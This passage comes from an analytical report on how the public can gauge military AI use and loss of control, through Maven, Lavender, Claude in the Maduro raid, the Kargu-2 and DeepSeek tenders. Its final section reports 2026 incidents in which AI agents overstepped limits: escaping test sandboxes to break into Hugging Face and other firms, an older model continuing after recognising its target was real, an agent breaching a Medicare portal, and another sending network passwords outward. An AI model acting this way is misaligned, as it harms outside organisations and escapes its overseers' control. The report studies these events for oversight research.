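The numbers are consistent with one another, and imply a fairly steady rate of 300 to 350 targets a day after the first day. A sworn statement also deserves more trust than a conference speech. But Stanley's office supports Maven, and he doesn't estimate how many targets the military would have struck without it. The number of strikes also doesn't measure how well the war went. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had conflated the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

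Maven's contribution to each strike is also unclear, because officials describe its role differently. Terrill reports that defence officials said they used Maven to identify the targets as well as to bomb them. Michael said in June that a skilled group of people still drew up the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could then help decide when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces. Both descriptions may be true of different units or different stages of the war. The difference is crucial for studying loss of control, because choosing targets gives an AI system much more authority than choosing when to strike them.

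Suppose officers at one headquarters choose every target and use Maven only to schedule the strikes. At another, Maven ranks possible targets and an officer approves the top entries after a few seconds each. If both have 200 users and strike 300 targets, their published figures would be identical. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions and how long they spent on each. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long officers spent on each target, because teams can work in parallel and may have chosen many of the targets months before.

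A user count can stay low even as software takes over more of the work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 staff. If a similar cell replaced most of its staff with Maven today, software would do far more of the work, but the cell would add only twenty people to the user count.

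Records exist that could show what Maven contributed to a particular strike. The Pentagon investigated how the military, which was using Maven, came to hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war. The full investigation remains unpublished, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

### What the inventories omit

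Most US federal agencies have to publish inventories of what they use AI for. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) explain in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* that the requirement exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses elsewhere in government.

The exemption covers the whole Department of Defense, not just its secret work. If the Department of Agriculture uses an AI system to predict when its trucks will need repairs, it has to list the system in a public inventory. The Army can leave out an identical system, along with anything it uses for targeting. Since the exemption covers routine uses as well as dangerous ones, readers can't infer that a system missing from the inventory is sensitive.

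The military keeps its own AI inventories, but *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, describes them as secret. Officials could therefore supply some of the missing evidence by releasing these inventories, perhaps with parts blacked out. But public inventories can also be unreliable. Government auditors found in 2023 that those of civilian agencies were incomplete or inaccurate.

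### What money can show

Budgets and contracts show more about combat than the user figures do, because the Pentagon has to ask Congress for money and name the companies it pays. Toh and Ayoub used budgets, contracts and interviews to trace military AI spending. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems" for 2026. The Air Force expects to spend $8.9 billion between 2025 and 2029 on AI-enabled drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft. Planned spending on Maven has risen to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original budget.

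None of these sums cleanly measures AI spending. The $13.4 billion includes the drones and weapons themselves but leaves out AI in other surveillance and weapons systems, maintenance forecasting and administration, so it overcounts in one way and undercounts in another. Toh and Ayoub don't try to correct for both errors, and it's hard to see how they could, since AI is often one component of an aircraft or a radar that the military would have bought anyway.

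Militaries can also sign contracts long before they use the technology. Toh and Ayoub estimate that AI-related programmes for autonomous systems and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. One example is an Army contract with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for headsets that would overlay information on a soldier's view of the battlefield. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril, a weapons company. Treating spending commitments as deployment would have meant counting this contract, one of the largest items on the list, years before soldiers had a working headset.

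Contract records are more useful for showing what the military wants a system to do. In January 2026, the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology to direct swarms of drones on a commander's orders. One successful entry plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions that machines can follow. This plan is much better evidence of how much authority a model might have than another million GenAI.mil users would be. A mistranslation could send the drones to the wrong place, and the record doesn't show whether a person would check the translation before the drones moved.

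Toh and Ayoub point out that parts of the Pentagon with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. By 2023, unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects, but nobody outside government can say what share of the total these make up. An analyst could use the unclassified data to show that the military is paying for autonomous weapons, but could not reliably use it to estimate the share of military AI that goes into weapons, because secrecy is likely to be more common in some categories than in others.

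### Looking for AI in public documents

Researchers can also try to measure government AI use without the government's help. Atkinson and O'Bryan do this by looking for AI-written text in documents that governments publish. They introduce their attempt with a story about the economist Armen Alchian, who worked out from public share prices in 1954 that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium.

The researchers collected 3,068 documents from ten sources, four American and six Chinese. The sources included the US Army journal *Military Review*, news from DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and commentary in the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. Documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, served as a baseline for those from 2024 to April 2026. The researchers ran every document through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into passages, classifies each one and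 reports what fraction of the whole seems to be AI-generated.

In 2021 the average fraction was close to zero for every source. By 2026 it had risen to 7% for the Chinese sources and 5% for the American ones, and the increase was statistically significant in four of the ten sources. The confidence intervals for the two countries, 2% to 12% and 1% to 11%, overlap almost completely, so the results are not good evidence that Chinese officials use AI more than American officials do. An average of 5% could mean either that AI wrote one document in twenty from start to finish or that it wrote a sentence or two in each.

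The two highest American scores came from military sources, at 10% for *Military Review* and 8% for DARPA news. The White House science office and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, showed no sign of AI writing. This is weak evidence that the US military adopted AI faster than the civilian government, because the 2026 sample has only 13 documents from DARPA and 5 from the White House office, and the interval for DARPA runs from zero to 20%. Journal essays and regulations are also very different kinds of writing, and lawyers may check every word of a regulation.

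The choice of detector is another reason for caution. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent evaluations that rate Pangram as the strongest commercial option, but they acknowledge that it has had little independent testing in Chinese and that writers can deliberately evade detectors. Pangram also helped fund the study. Repeating the study with a second detector would address much of this and would take few resources, because the documents are public.

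The pilot doesn't depend on the Pentagon's cooperation, so a journalist or a university could run it every month and notice a change before any official announced one. But it can detect AI only in what the military chooses to publish. An army could use AI in every targeting decision and still score zero if the editors of its journal had banned chatbots.

### Testing how far cadets trust an algorithm

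Kahn and colleagues tested how people make decisions when an algorithm advises them. Their study is less independent of the military, since they ran the experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, where one of the three researchers works. But it measures reliance on AI directly, which the user figures don't.

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which might be right or wrong, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The cadets could then keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from a 2022 survey in nine countries who had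 done the same task, were 25 or younger and had been to university.

The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are low partly because the advice was right in many of the trials. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but this made almost no difference for the public.

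Differences in skill may also explain part of the gap between the public and the cadets. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, about as many as they would have by guessing, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who can't tell the planes apart has good reason to take advice, so some of what the study calls automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine, may be sensible deference. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, which makes it less likely that skill explains the whole gap. The surveys were also three years apart. ChatGPT was released in that time, and the cadets reported much more experience with AI, so the results can't separate the effect of military training from the effect of greater exposure to chatbots.

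Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected the algorithm's correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are probably too high. The analysis was supposed to cover only trials where the algorithm's advice differed from the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets each did five of the easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should be only about 524 trials with algorithmic advice in total. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include trials where the advice matched the first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as having rejected its advice.

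People with military training may be less inclined to trust a machine blindly, which is encouraging for avoiding loss of control. The evidence comes from a 12-minute survey about silhouettes, taken for a few bonus points by students who had not yet served as officers. The experiment covered only the mistake of following bad advice and couldn't test whether people miss a danger when the system raises no alarm. Individual judgement may also matter less than orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a unit's procedures require its members to trust a system more than it deserves, even a well-calibrated officer will make the mistake.

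### Office work and combat within the military

Public evidence on the US military's use of AI is better for office work than for combat. The Pentagon has published the number of prompts, uploaded documents and agent sessions for GenAI.mil, and officials have given examples of its use. Michael described staff using AI to draft job descriptions and to write a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. The usage figures for Maven are mostly counts of users and targets, with little about how those users arrived at the targets. The document pilot also involves office work, in this case essays, press releases and regulations. Spending data are the main exception, because drones and targeting software cost enough to appear in the budget under their own names.

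This evidence could give a misleading impression of what military AI is for. Christina Dance, an adviser at the software company Workday, says in MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* that the department isn't putting agents "at the pointy end of the spear" and is using them for paperwork. That may well be true of GenAI.mil, but it isn't a safe description of the whole department, which is also paying for drone swarms that take spoken orders through a language model.

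Even for office work, the evidence on military AI use is poor by civilian standards. The Pentagon has published nothing for GenAI.mil comparable to Anthropic's data on tasks and autonomy. In February DefenseScoop described the department as "broadly unforthcoming" about how people used the platform. If the department released more about it, outsiders would learn a good deal about tasks such as report writing but still very little about targeting.

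The two kinds of use may also become harder to tell apart. GenAI.mil currently handles unclassified material, some of it sensitive, but Mazol said in September that the department would extend the same commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks. If officials keep publishing a single total, an officer who plans a raid with Gemini on a top-secret network and a clerk who uses Gemini to draft a job description will each add one to it.

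## Military use: leaks, anonymous sources and disputed claims

Official figures reveal little about how AI is used in combat, so outsiders learn about it mostly from leaked records, anonymous insiders and governments accusing one another. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know who made it, how many people knew it independently, what the army or company concerned confirmed or denied, and what remains unknown. The number of articles reporting a claim doesn't help, because they may all rely on the same official.

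### Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models

In February 2025, the Associated Press (AP) published figures from internal company records on the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, found that this use was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than shortly before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They also interviewed current and former Israeli officials and company employees.

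The reporters didn't publish the amounts behind the 200-fold increase. It could mean, for example, that the army went from machine-translating 10 phone calls a day before the war to 2,000, or from 1,000 to 200,000. The figure shows that use rose enormously, but not how much of the army's intelligence work depended on it.

Another leak produced a different ratio for the same month. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* draws on commercial records from Israel's Defence Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. It reports that the army's consumption of Microsoft's AI services in March 2024 was 64 times its level in the month before the war. The two investigations used different baselines and may have counted different things, so both figures could be right. They are also less independent than they appear, because both sets of documents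 describe the same supplier's sales and may overlap.

Translation made up about half of average monthly consumption in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The army had started buying GPT-4 only in August 2023, so pre-war consumption of the model was bound to be low. This makes the 20-fold rise that +972 Magazine reports for GPT-4 less striking.

Neither set of documents shows what individual units did with the tools. About a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, which suggests intelligence or combat use more than office work. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he used Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to search huge collections of text, and that the army could check the results against its own targeting systems. An officer also described targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew.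 Company records support the claim that use rose, but the link to targeting depends on the testimony of a few officers.

Microsoft declined to comment on AP's original findings. Three months later, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reported that the company had acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used them to target or harm people in Gaza, or had broken its terms of use. In the statement as AP reported it, Microsoft did not dispute the usage figures. The company had hired an outside firm to help investigate, but did not name the firm or publish its report.

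Microsoft also conceded that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, so its finding of "no evidence" is weakest for isolated systems, which are also the most likely to serve combat units. In September 2025, after The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft reviewed its business records, found support for parts of the story and cut off some of the services. Microsoft had missed this in May, so its failure to find evidence of targeting isn't strong reassurance.

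The AP case shows that logs of military AI use exist. Cloud companies have to meter their services to bill customers, including militaries. Anthropic publishes analyses of its civilian logs, whereas the public saw Microsoft's military figures only because insiders shared them. Those figures were a few ratios without the definitions or underlying counts, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement for a later month.

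### Lavender and the six officers

The most detailed public account of AI in targeting is based on testimony rather than data. For *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience of AI-assisted targeting.

The officers described Lavender as a machine-learning system that gave most of Gaza's residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. According to the officers, the army approved Lavender's lists for wide use after checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90% of them correct. They said some officers then spent around 20 seconds on each target,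 mainly to confirm that it was a man. They also said that commanders, not Lavender, had decided to permit the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

If the 10% error rate from the sample held for the whole list of 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about five working weeks. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what happened, because nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked or how long officers usually took.

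Six first-hand witnesses are a lot for a story of this kind. The Guardian also published their accounts, but it used the same six interviews, so its article adds no new witnesses. The officers may not be typical, because someone disturbed by what he took part in has more reason to contact a journalist than a colleague who thought the checks were adequate. They may still be right about what they saw, but it's risky to assume that every unit worked in the same way.

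The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In effect, the army acknowledged that such a system existed but disputed what it did. A senior officer in Israel's signals-intelligence unit had said publicly in 2023 that the unit used machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups, which is hard to reconcile with the denial.

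By February 2025, the army was telling Mednick and colleagues that its analysts used AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, and that these produced more targets faster without losing accuracy. It still insisted that analysts examined the targets independently. So the army now agrees with its critics that AI helps to find targets, but they still disagree about how carefully people check them. The checking matters more for loss of control, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has little chance of noticing that the machine is wrong. As with Maven, records of approval times and refusals could largely settle this disagreement.

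### Claude and the raid on Caracas

The evidence that Claude played some part in capturing Maduro comes from anonymous sources cited by two American news organisations. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude through Palantir, the company behind Maven. Two sources told Axios that the military had used it during the operation itself, not just in preparation. Nobody outside the newsrooms can tell whether the Journal and Axios spoke to the same people, so there may be only two independent sources. Many other outlets repeated these reports without adding evidence.

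Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic confirmed that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Maduro. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used, suggesting that the company "might not approve if it was". The official's "if" leaves open whether the military used it. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) repeats the Journal's account that an Anthropic employee asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used. Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Hegseth repeated the accusation at a meeting on 24 February and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it again.

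The dispute went to court, which produced some sworn evidence. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and in March Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then stated in a declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the evidence didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to that use.

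The same court order contradicts the unnamed source who told Fox News that Anthropic could see classified use of Claude. The judge accepted as undisputed that Anthropic can't view the department's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. As with Microsoft's sales to Israel, a record exists, but in this case even the model's developer can't see it. These facts come from Anthropic's own evidence, but they are more credible than the anonymous claim because the government didn't rebut them, even though it was trying to prove in court that Anthropic had too much access to its systems.

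Later coverage made the case look better established than it was. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate order excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Martinez (2026), in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, presented the ruling as a source of new information about the raid, although she concedes that the judges didn't name the operation and that Claude's function remains undisclosed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the link to Maduro came from media reports that Anthropic itself had submitted to the court as evidence. Other journalists then cited the court for a claim that came from earlier press reports, which made it look official although no new witness had come forward.

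The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April order in which the appeals judges wrote that the department had been using Claude in connection with "various military operations" since 2024. The order is good evidence that the American military uses Claude in operations, but it doesn't show what Claude did in Caracas. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider its September ruling, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, but a new hearing probably wouldn't show that either, because the legal argument is about whether the Pentagon could exclude the company.

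Claude's role could have been anything from trivial to decisive. It might have summarised intercepted messages for a planner who also read the originals, or chosen which air-defence sites to bomb. Small Wars Journal (2026) wrote that the mission "reportedly included AI-enabled targeting" that helped bomb several sites. Axios was less specific, noting only that the military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

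### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. In March 2021, a long report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country, described attacks a year earlier on retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Many readers took a few lines of the report as the first documented case of a machine selecting and attacking people on its own.

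The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating forces. This doesn't specify which of the two kinds of weapon hit whom, and "remotely engaged" could even suggest a human operator. The panel added that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". That describes what the weapons could do, but doesn't identify an occasion when one of them selected and attacked a person with no operator involved.

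Press coverage presented the panel's report as evidence of a possible first autonomous killing. The panel had reported heavy casualties among Haftar's forces but did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2 acting autonomously. The autonomy claim had one official source, and the many articles about it were commentary on the same passage. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. However, STM had advertised the Kargu with both autonomous and manual modes.

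Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it can't easily show whether a soldier or the drone's own software was guiding it, because the debris would look much the same. Investigators would need the drone's internal records, the operator's control unit or testimony from whoever launched it. They would also have to agree on what counts as autonomous. Some older weapons, such as Israel's Harpy, can search an area for enemy radar and attack it without further instructions, so the claim that Libya saw the first autonomous attack depends partly on whether the target has to be a person.

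The passage is still useful evidence that someone probably used a weapon with autonomous features in a war, but it doesn't show that people lost control of it. Even if a Kargu-2 did find its own target, a commander may have launched it to do that.

### China, seen through its shopping lists

Outsiders studying China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have few leaks like those that exposed Israel's purchases. They rely heavily on procurement notices, in which military units and defence companies invite bids or announce purchases. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Like the American spending figures, this estimate leaves out classified purchases.

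In June 2025, Reuters quoted an unnamed senior US official as saying that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models anyone can download, was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official said the company's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related defence organisations. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement data.

In a separate investigation that October, Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and procurement records, and found about a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The official's larger total covered a wider group of organisations, so the two numbers don't conflict. The journalists' own search makes it much more credible that parts of the PLA wanted products built on DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't confirm the official's total or show what soldiers did with the products.

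A tender is several steps away from battlefield use. Suppose a military hospital invites bids for a computer that can run DeepSeek to summarise patient records, and an air force institute invites bids for a system that uses the same model to suggest flight plans for attack drones. Each tender mentions DeepSeek once, but the hospital might receive its computer within weeks while the institute's project never leaves the laboratory. Even if both projects succeeded, the tenders wouldn't show whether anyone had to approve the drones' flight plans.

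DeepSeek's model is open, so an army can run it on its own computers without any relationship with the company and without the company knowing. Evidence that a PLA unit uses DeepSeek therefore isn't by itself evidence that the company works for the PLA, though the US official alleged both. As with any model that users run themselves, the supplier may also have no log of its use that could leak.

Procurement notices are usually better evidence of what an army wants than official speeches or a rival's accusations. They are read mainly by potential suppliers, who need to know what to build, so the buyer has a reason to describe the requirement accurately. However, governments can withhold sensitive notices, and bidders can add a fashionable model's name to an ordinary product.

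### Why the errors run both ways

Secrecy hides some military uses of AI, so a count of known cases is almost certainly too low. But some reported cases may be false, and others may overstate how important AI was. People who make claims about military AI often gain by exaggerating its use, and sometimes the same people gain by playing it down to a different audience.

Companies that sell weapons have a reason to advertise more autonomy than their products can deliver. Once that autonomy becomes embarrassing, they have a reason to stress human control instead, as STM did after the Libya report. An outsider can't assume that STM's advertised claims of autonomy were true just because they became unflattering, since STM may have exaggerated them.

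Officials may want to show Congress or a foreign enemy that AI has made their forces faster, or to use a military operation to win an argument at home. The official who accused Anthropic of questioning the Maduro raid did so while the Pentagon was pressing the company to drop its remaining restrictions, and the story made Anthropic look like an unreliable supplier. Anthropic also had a motive to deny the accusation, because it wanted to keep a contract worth up to $200 million. These motives don't prove that either side lied, but they are reasons to want a document or a third witness.

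Governments also have reasons to exaggerate what their rivals can do. The US official who warned about DeepSeek also accused the company of evading American controls on chip exports, so the military claim helped to make the case for stricter controls. For a government whose power stations keep failing, a foreign attack is a more convenient explanation than poor maintenance. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a British defence institute's analysis of the American cyber operations that may have supported the Caracas raid, notes that Maduro had earlier blamed US cyber capabilities without offering any evidence.

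Critics of military AI have their own reasons to present a system as powerful, because a ban is easier to argue for if the system chooses whom to kill than if it only searches a database. Campaigners and armies can therefore exaggerate in the same direction. A general who calls AI a "game changer" and an activist who calls it a killing machine are both saying that AI made a large difference. Since both may be exaggerating, their agreement is weak evidence that it did.

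More interesting cases are also more likely to leak. Suppose an army has 1,000 units that use AI for paperwork and 10 that use it to choose targets. If journalists report on one of the paperwork units and five of the targeting units, a reader who treats the coverage as a fair sample will conclude that targeting is five times as common as paperwork, when it is actually a hundredth as common. This selection can make military AI look more dangerous than it typically is, even if every story is accurate.

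Striking cases are more tempting to leak, but secrecy can make the gravest uses less likely to come out, because fewer people may be able to leak them and the penalty is heavier. A program that helps to plan nuclear strikes might be known to forty people, who could all go to prison for mentioning it, while an office chatbot may have a million users who can complain about it. The known cases could therefore overrepresent moderately secret uses, such as Lavender, and miss both the dull and the most closely guarded ones.

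People's willingness to discuss military AI also changes over time. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, people involved with Maven who were "until recently, remarkably tight-lipped" have begun to talk about it. A researcher who counted reports of AI in targeting each year could mistake this openness for a surge in use. If the system later embarrassed the Pentagon and its staff went quiet again, the count would fall even if use stayed the same.

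## Reports of AI systems acting outside their instructions

Counts of users and military strikes show that people rely on AI, but not how well they control it. Reports of AI systems acting outside their instructions are more direct evidence of that. Each describes a case where some control failed, and the better ones record who noticed and how long it took. If an agent enters another organisation's computers and nobody notices for three months, oversight has failed, even if few people use that agent.

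The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 are evidence about the steps before a loss of control, such as whether agents go beyond what people asked for and whether anyone finds out in time. None of the incidents was itself a loss of control in the narrow sense, because people could still stop the systems.

### The disclosures of 2026

In July, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected, stopped and disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) announced the following week, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

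OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk by OpenAI and writes that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face already had. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement if the company had spotted odd behaviour without knowing where it led. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's own technical report, that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

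The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic began the review on 23 July. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July. The two organisations that it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

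Anthropic's three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. Irregular also notified Meta and Google of incidents involving their models, but journalists reported both before the companies did. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after the news site The Information had reported it. Meta did not say when the incident happened.

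Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity firm Irregular told the affected developers in late July. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google said it hadn't needed to announce them because Gemini had stopped itself and the safety checks had worked.

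The Australian case also took more than three months to become public. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it the next day.

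Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed it. The harm seems to have been small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

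### Evidence about laboratories

Most of these incidents came to light because Hugging Face caught one of them. Its discovery led to OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's review. After the attack, OpenAI's own review uncovered the Medicare breach. Irregular warned the other developers in the same weeks. A count of public reports at the end of June would have missed every incident described here from April, May and June.

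The incidents are also not all independent. They affected at least nine outside organisations, but seven of those cases, the ones involving Anthropic, Meta and Google, go back to what Irregular describes as the same fault in its test environment, which gave the models internet access they weren't supposed to have. The Hugging Face case was different because OpenAI's agent found its own way onto the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

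It is debatable whether all the models acted outside their instructions. Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional target, told it that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. The company therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits much of what happened, but in four of the six runs an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on. The newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic rightly warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) more bluntly calls its own models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

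All of these incidents happened while developers were training, testing or running models internally. In the hacking tests, the developers had switched off or reduced some safeguards to see what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI laboratories struggled to contain and monitor their own agents in 2026, but weaker evidence that a retailer or tax office would have the same trouble with a finished product.

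The Medicare breach is closer to ordinary delegation, because many offices might ask an agent to look up health spending and nobody had asked this one to hack anything. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* describes a similar but milder case. An Anthropic test model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's real website.

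At least one report comes from everyday use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, discusses an ABC News story about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The harm was trivial, but the case is more directly relevant to delegation across the economy than any of the break-ins, because a customer was using the assistant for its normal purpose.

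### No comparable report from an armed force

No armed force or defence ministry appears to have published a comparable account of one of its own AI systems exceeding its instructions. The two closest cases both concern the US military and come from journalists citing unnamed sources.

The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) summarises an investigation WIRED published on 29 October. WIRED's sources said a contractor working for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system used by several intelligence agencies. The agent ran there for two months before anyone identified it, and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, but would not say who conducted it. The Pentagon declined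 to comment on its networks.

Even if WIRED's sources are right, the clearest breach of the rules was by the contractor, who gave the agent administrative access. The public accounts don't establish whether the agent sent the data on its own initiative or as part of a task. The case is clearer evidence of poor oversight of an agent on a military network than of an agent disobeying.

In the other case, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, four sources told CNN that an analyst had asked a chatbot what a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into an intelligence report, which circulated widely. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

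This chatbot did what the analyst asked but got the answer wrong, so the episode belongs in a different category from the cases where agents broke into other people's systems. It still matters more for military scenarios than many of those cases, because the chatbot needed no special powers to bring two nuclear states close to a confrontation. Human checks worked, but only after several people had acted on the report.

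### Who has to report

Two duties in the European Union's AI Act could add to the civilian record. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Article 73 will have little effect for now, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

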